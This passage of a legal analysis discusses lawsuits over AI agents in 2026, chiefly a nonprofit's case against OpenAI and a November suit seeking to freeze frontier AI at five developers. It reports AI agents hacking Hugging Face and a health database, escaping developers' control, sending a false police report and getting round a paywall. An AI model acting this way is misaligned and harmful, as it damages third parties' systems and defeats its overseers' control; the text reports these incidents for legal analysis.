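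Iowa's lawsuit could also lead to an order. Iowa was one of eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October, mostly over harm to ChatGPT's users. Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

### Whether LASST's case is still needed

If LASST only wanted OpenAI to stop hacking people, it could reasonably leave the job to Bonta. He has more lawyers and stronger powers, and if he wins a good injunction first, a second judge would have little reason to issue another. A judge could also pause LASST's case until the state's is over.

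LASST has two reasons to continue its own case. Bonta might settle on terms that LASST considers too weak, as he did over OpenAI's restructuring. An attorney general also has many other priorities and eventually leaves office. LASST could not veto a settlement, but if its own case were still pending, OpenAI would have to deal with it separately.

LASST's CDAFA claim could also require a judge to decide whether a company "knows" what its AI agents know, and what AB 316 adds. The state may not need to answer that question, because Bonta could win everything he wants by proving that OpenAI was reckless and misled people. A decision on this would come closer to the ruling on responsibility that Whitmer wants. But LASST could lose on that point, and a ruling against it would be a problem for later plaintiffs even though it would not be binding.

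In the meantime, the state's case probably helps LASST, because a small nonprofit's claims are harder to dismiss as "completely without merit" when California's attorney general is bringing similar ones. The 80 losses of control are also useful evidence that OpenAI's agents might break out again, particularly if some happened after OpenAI tightened its controls in August. LASST could still add them to its complaint, which it can normally amend once without the judge's permission if it acts early enough.

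### Whether LASST influenced the state

Bonta served his subpoena the day after LASST sued, but his investigation was already under way. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed Politico's report of the investigation on 6 September, more than three weeks before LASST filed. Bonta said then that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". His staff are unlikely to have written the subpoena overnight in response to LASST's complaint.

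Bonta also had his own reasons to act. When he allowed the restructuring, he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". The hack, less than nine months later, made that assurance look optimistic. Other officials were acting at the same time. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports, from the day before Bonta announced his subpoena, that an FTC investigation into OpenAI and other developers was escalating.

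Both complaints argue that OpenAI made the public bear the consequences of its unsafe experiments. LASST made the argument first, but it is a common criticism of dangerous businesses, and Bonta's lawyers could easily have thought of it themselves.

LASST may have had some influence earlier. It had been writing to Bonta about OpenAI since April 2025, and it says it briefed regulators, among others, after the hack. No public evidence shows that Bonta's staff attended one of those briefings. If they did, their attendance would be the best evidence of a connection and would also help LASST's claim to standing.

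## The November 2026 suit against five AI companies

Six weeks after suing OpenAI, LASST helped bring a much bigger case. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked San Francisco Superior Court to stop five AI developers from building systems more capable than those they already had. Most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened, and much of their evidence consists of the developers' own predictions that it might.

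LASST and Gerstein Harrow act only as lawyers in this case. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund; Public Citizen, a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; and the Alliance for Secure AI. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, and the suit names seven legal entities as defendants.

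The lead lawyer appears to be Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, whose name comes first on the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs. Platkin is not a California lawyer and still needed the court's permission to appear. California gives that permission only to outside lawyers who work with a member of its bar. Jason Harrow and Tyler Whitmer, whose names come next, are both members of the California bar.

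### The five practices

The 63-page complaint uses both the "unlawful" and "unfair" grounds of the UCL, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful.

| Practice | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|
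| Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems | Developers' statements that this is close |
| Developing AGI or superintelligence | A Google DeepMind paper that considers AGI plausible by 2030 |
| Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks | Executives' warnings about bioweapons, cyberattacks and extinction |
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | The break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian government health database |
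| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | The July escape and later reports of other losses of control |

The plaintiffs need a law that each of the five practices breaks, and they seem to rely on public nuisance for all of them. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computers. These accusations closely follow the definition of a nuisance in California's Civil Code. Hacking may also violate CDAFA if a company had the knowledge that law requires. But no California statute prohibits building AGI, so the plaintiffs need a claim as broad as nuisance to challenge it.

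The nuisance claim raises a problem that LASST did not have in September. Under the Civil Code, a private person may sue over a public nuisance if it is specially injurious to that person, "but not otherwise". The plaintiffs can try to avoid this rule by suing under the UCL, just as LASST tried to avoid CDAFA's rule about who may sue. However, under *Cel-Tech* a UCL claim fails if another law bars it, and "but not otherwise" looks much more like a bar than anything in CDAFA. California's attorney general does not have this problem, because a separate section of the Civil Code lets public officials act against a public nuisance. The state cited that section in its own suit, which followed four days later.

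The word "deploying" could also be a problem for the plaintiffs. It normally means putting a system to use, and the research model behind most of the July attack was still in testing. The companies could argue that a laboratory test is not deployment. A judge might reject that argument because the agents did real damage outside the laboratory, but the plaintiffs would have to persuade the judge.

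### The executives' warnings

The plaintiffs quote a leader or a research paper from each of the five companies. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and the Google DeepMind paper mentions harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote more mildly about making sure that humanity keeps control of superintelligence.

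These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the danger. That could matter a great deal for the nuisance claim, as it did in the California lead paint case. The plaintiffs can prove this general knowledge from interviews and blog posts, whereas in the September case LASST has to find out what OpenAI's staff knew about particular break-ins.

The statements are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Amodei was estimating how the whole future of AI might go, which depends on governments, criminals and other developers as well as on Anthropic. Altman's remarks date from 2015, and the blog post the plaintiffs cite came out months before OpenAI existed. Musk made the "demon" comparison in 2014, when SpaceX had no AI division and he was warning about other people's work. A judge could reasonably treat all these statements as opinion.

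Two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident might be too costly for the entire insurance industry to cover. Companies do list remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. But their lawyers check every sentence, so Anthropic could not easily dismiss this one as a careless remark.

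Using warnings in this way may lead executives to stop giving them, since a developer that assured everyone its models were harmless would have left the plaintiffs with less to quote. The risk is real for interviews and research papers, but smaller for companies that sell shares to the public, because securities law requires them to disclose serious risks.

Hetzscholdt, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a different criticism. The plaintiffs argue that the companies cannot control systems they do not fully understand, and he replies that incomplete understanding does not mean a lack of control. People cannot predict everything that aircraft or medicines will do, but they use them because they can test them and limit the risks. The distinction is sound, but his examples help the plaintiffs more than he suggests, since regulators must approve an aircraft or a medicine before anyone can sell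 it, and no American regulator does that for AI models. The plaintiffs write that no other industry may treat its own unsafe products "as inevitable".

### Past incidents and future harm

The incidents in the complaint's introduction are real but fairly small. Besides OpenAI's known hacking incidents, they involve an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another that got around a paywall to read vote counts in Georgia. The plaintiffs also cite reports that developers were investigating thousands of similar events. They plausibly argue that more capable systems will do worse, but a false police tip is far less serious than the death of everyone on Earth.

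All the incidents named in the introduction involve OpenAI or Anthropic. The plaintiffs will need evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX as well, because a court would not normally restrain one company for what another company's agents did. This point helps Meta most, because its chief executive also gave the mildest warning.

The UCL allows a court to act early because it covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, as well as those who already have. Courts can also stop a nuisance before it begins, but they generally want to see that harm is reasonably likely, and a sincere fear is not enough.

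In 2008 two men made a similar plea when they sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm gave them no standing. The AI plaintiffs are better placed in one important way, because the people running the AI companies say their technology might be unsafe, while the physicists who ran the collider said it was safe.

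Earlier cases against OpenAI faced similar objections or were open to them. Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* is by a Hawaii resident who asked a federal court to keep the company's products out of the state. In another case, over personal data, Microsoft's lawyers objected to 198 pages of "doomsday hyperbole" and said the plaintiffs had failed to identify "any harm they individually suffered", according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*.

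The November plaintiffs have tried to close that gap with the argument LASST used in September. They say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers of each company's models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) mentions this claim specifically for Irreplaceable Education Fund. The diversion is an injury that has already happened, so the plaintiffs can have standing even if the catastrophe never comes.

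The four plaintiffs still have to meet the Aetna test. Public Citizen has more than fifty years of consumer advocacy behind it, so it should have little difficulty proving that it has a genuine mission. The case can continue even if only one of the plaintiffs has standing.

The plaintiffs may have more difficulty showing which company caused their losses. LASST could connect its briefings to one event at one company. If a nonprofit's staff spent a month on the dangers of AI in general, Meta or Google could argue that the staff would have done the same work even if that company had never built a model. Separate records for each of the five companies would help the plaintiffs.

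### What the order would do

The plaintiffs want each company prohibited from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable system on 12 November 2026. They also want the companies prohibited from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

Neither prohibition depends on what anyone knew, so they avoid the weakness of LASST's proposed ban on "knowingly" accessing computers, but they have other weaknesses. A new model may be better at writing software and worse at chemistry, and the companies would need to know whether that made it "more capable" before they risked contempt of court. The ban would also cover a model that was both more capable and demonstrably safer.

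The second prohibition is narrower and perhaps easier to defend. It covers the step the plaintiffs consider most dangerous, when AI improves itself faster than people can follow. But engineers already use AI agents for much of their programming, and a judge would have to decide when an agent stops assisting with research and starts directing it.

The freeze would hold each of the five companies at its own level, so a developer that was behind in November could never catch up with the leader, while a company outside the lawsuit could overtake all of them. SpaceX, headquartered in Texas, might argue that the UCL does not apply to what it does there. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the UCL to work that non-residents did in other states.

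Timing may be the biggest practical problem. News reports mention no request for a preliminary injunction, and a trial could be years away. If the companies kept releasing better models in the meantime, an order tied to November 2026 would require them to withdraw products that people had used for years, which few judges would want to do. The plaintiffs would need either a fast interim order or a new baseline.

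Other plaintiffs have asked for less. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Nobody knows how to prove that yet, so the result might be much the same for some time, though a company could at least work towards meeting the condition. Florida's request for outside guardrails is conditional too. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports the state's argument that OpenAI cannot regulate its own technology.

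### The companies' responses

Meta declined to comment to Reuters on the November suit, and the other four companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny found no formal response or ruling as of 13 November. The latest report on the case, Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026), appeared on 18 November. The companies' responses may not be due until about 10 February 2027.

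OpenAI's answer to Florida suggests how it might respond to this suit. In September, its spokesperson, Pusateri, said the company wanted policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company". That was a fair complaint about a case against OpenAI alone. It is weaker against a suit that names five developers, though OpenAI could still point to those the plaintiffs left out.

### How the case differs from LASST's own

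| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| LASST's role | Plaintiff and lawyer | Lawyer only |
| Defendants | OpenAI's two organisations | Five developers, through seven entities |
| Main harm | A break-in that OpenAI admits | Some past incidents and a possible catastrophe |
| Law behind the "unlawful" claim | CDAFA | Public nuisance |
| Main order | No knowing access to computers without permission | No system more capable than those of 12 November |

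Both groups of plaintiffs use the UCL to enforce another law, claim diverted resources as their injury and ask for an injunction. The limit on removal by a defendant in its home state should help keep this suit in state court too, since four of the five developers have their headquarters in California. If an appeals court reads the Aetna decision narrowly in one case, the other will be weaker too.

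Under the unfairness claim, the judge would have to weigh the benefits of every future model against a disaster of unknown probability, rather than one round of tests against one break-in. Anyone who takes Amodei's 25 per cent literally will conclude that the danger outweighs almost any benefit. Someone who thinks the true figure is close to zero will conclude the opposite, and neither can prove their figure.

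The companies could also raise defences that would be of little use to OpenAI in September. They might argue that the First Amendment protects developing systems that produce text, but this argument would not be a very convincing defence for breaking into a server.

### Whether a court should decide this

Lawyers had doubts about this kind of case before anyone filed one. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, subtitled "Not So Fast, Attys Say", discussed whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post by a non-lawyer on the forum LessWrong, notes that the law already forbids reckless endangerment and public nuisances, but concludes that American courts set a high bar for such claims.

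The first argument for going to court is that nobody else has stopped the companies. Congress has not regulated the technology, and President Trump has mostly encouraged developers to police themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on 29 September that calls for outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that the accord has no mandatory timeline or penalties. California's laws on nuisance and unfair business practices are already in force, and lawmakers wrote them broadly so that courts could deal with new kinds of harm without a new statute each time.

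The plaintiffs argue that competition pushes every developer to build more capable systems, and some chief executives have said they would like to slow down. But if the companies agree to slow down together, they risk breaking antitrust law. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026) describes a case that accuses four of them of making such an agreement. An injunction could avoid this problem because it would bind all five companies at once without any agreement between them.

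Suing for damages after the harm would not work for the worst risks, because no company could pay for a large enough disaster, and after the very largest there would be nobody to sue. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, discusses this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He proposes making developers pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic, which would give them a reason to be careful while leaving them free to continue developing AI. The November plaintiffs go much further, perhaps because they do not believe that care would be enough.

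On the other side, a judge in San Francisco is not well equipped to run AI policy. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states sued five power companies for public nuisance, seeking limits on their carbon emissions. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the states, and Justice Ginsburg wrote that federal judges "lack the scientific, economic, and technological resources" of an expert agency. Judges also hear mainly from the parties in front of them. A hospital that hoped to use next year's model would have no automatic right to be heard in the November case, nor would the millions of people a freeze would affect.

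That precedent helps the companies less than it seems to. The Supreme Court ruled as it did because Congress had already given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of controlling emissions. The Court did not decide whether the states could sue under state law. No federal agency has a comparable job for advanced AI, so if judges declined to act because an agency would do the job better, no one would do it.

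Eric Johnson, another law professor, has an answer to the point about expertise. His paper on the collider, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), argues that judges can examine the people who vouch for a project's safety, including whether they have a stake in the outcome, without mastering the physics. Courts routinely do this with witnesses. The approach would suit the AI case well, because the companies' assurances come from people who stand to make a great deal of money.

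The companies' better argument is that lawmakers, rather than courts, should decide how to regulate advanced AI. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The following year he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency. It is hard to believe that the state had already banned AGI development through a nineteenth-century nuisance law. The plaintiffs can answer that SB 53 does not permit anyone to endanger the public. Under *Cel-Tech*, that may be enough to let the claim proceed, but it does little to strengthen the case for a complete freeze.

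There is also a case for leaving the matter to the federal government. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in *1,000 AI Bills* (2025) that Congress should stop the states from each setting their own rules for AI development. They were writing about legislation, but one state judge's order to five national companies raises the same concern more sharply. The Trump administration has resisted large-scale regulation because it fears falling behind China, and a freeze on American developers would not slow Chinese ones. Someone who thinks the companies are close to losing control of their systems will find this unpersuasive, since a disaster would be just as bad if an American company caused it first. But weighing that risk against a foreign rival's progress is normally a job for elected governments.

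Swenson points out that the Democrats who won back Congress in November want to regulate AI. This weakens the argument that only courts can act, though a new law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Courts have halted a new technology before, in narrower circumstances. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the University of California from releasing genetically engineered bacteria on a crop field. The judges found that the government had approved the experiment without properly studying its environmental effects, as federal law required. They did not find that the bacteria were too dangerous. The ban lasted only until the government completed that study, and the trial went ahead in 1987. The AI plaintiffs have no such law to rely on and have asked for a ban with no stated end. A judge who shared their fears could still grant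 something closer to the 1985 order, such as a pause on a particular kind of training until independent experts had reviewed it.
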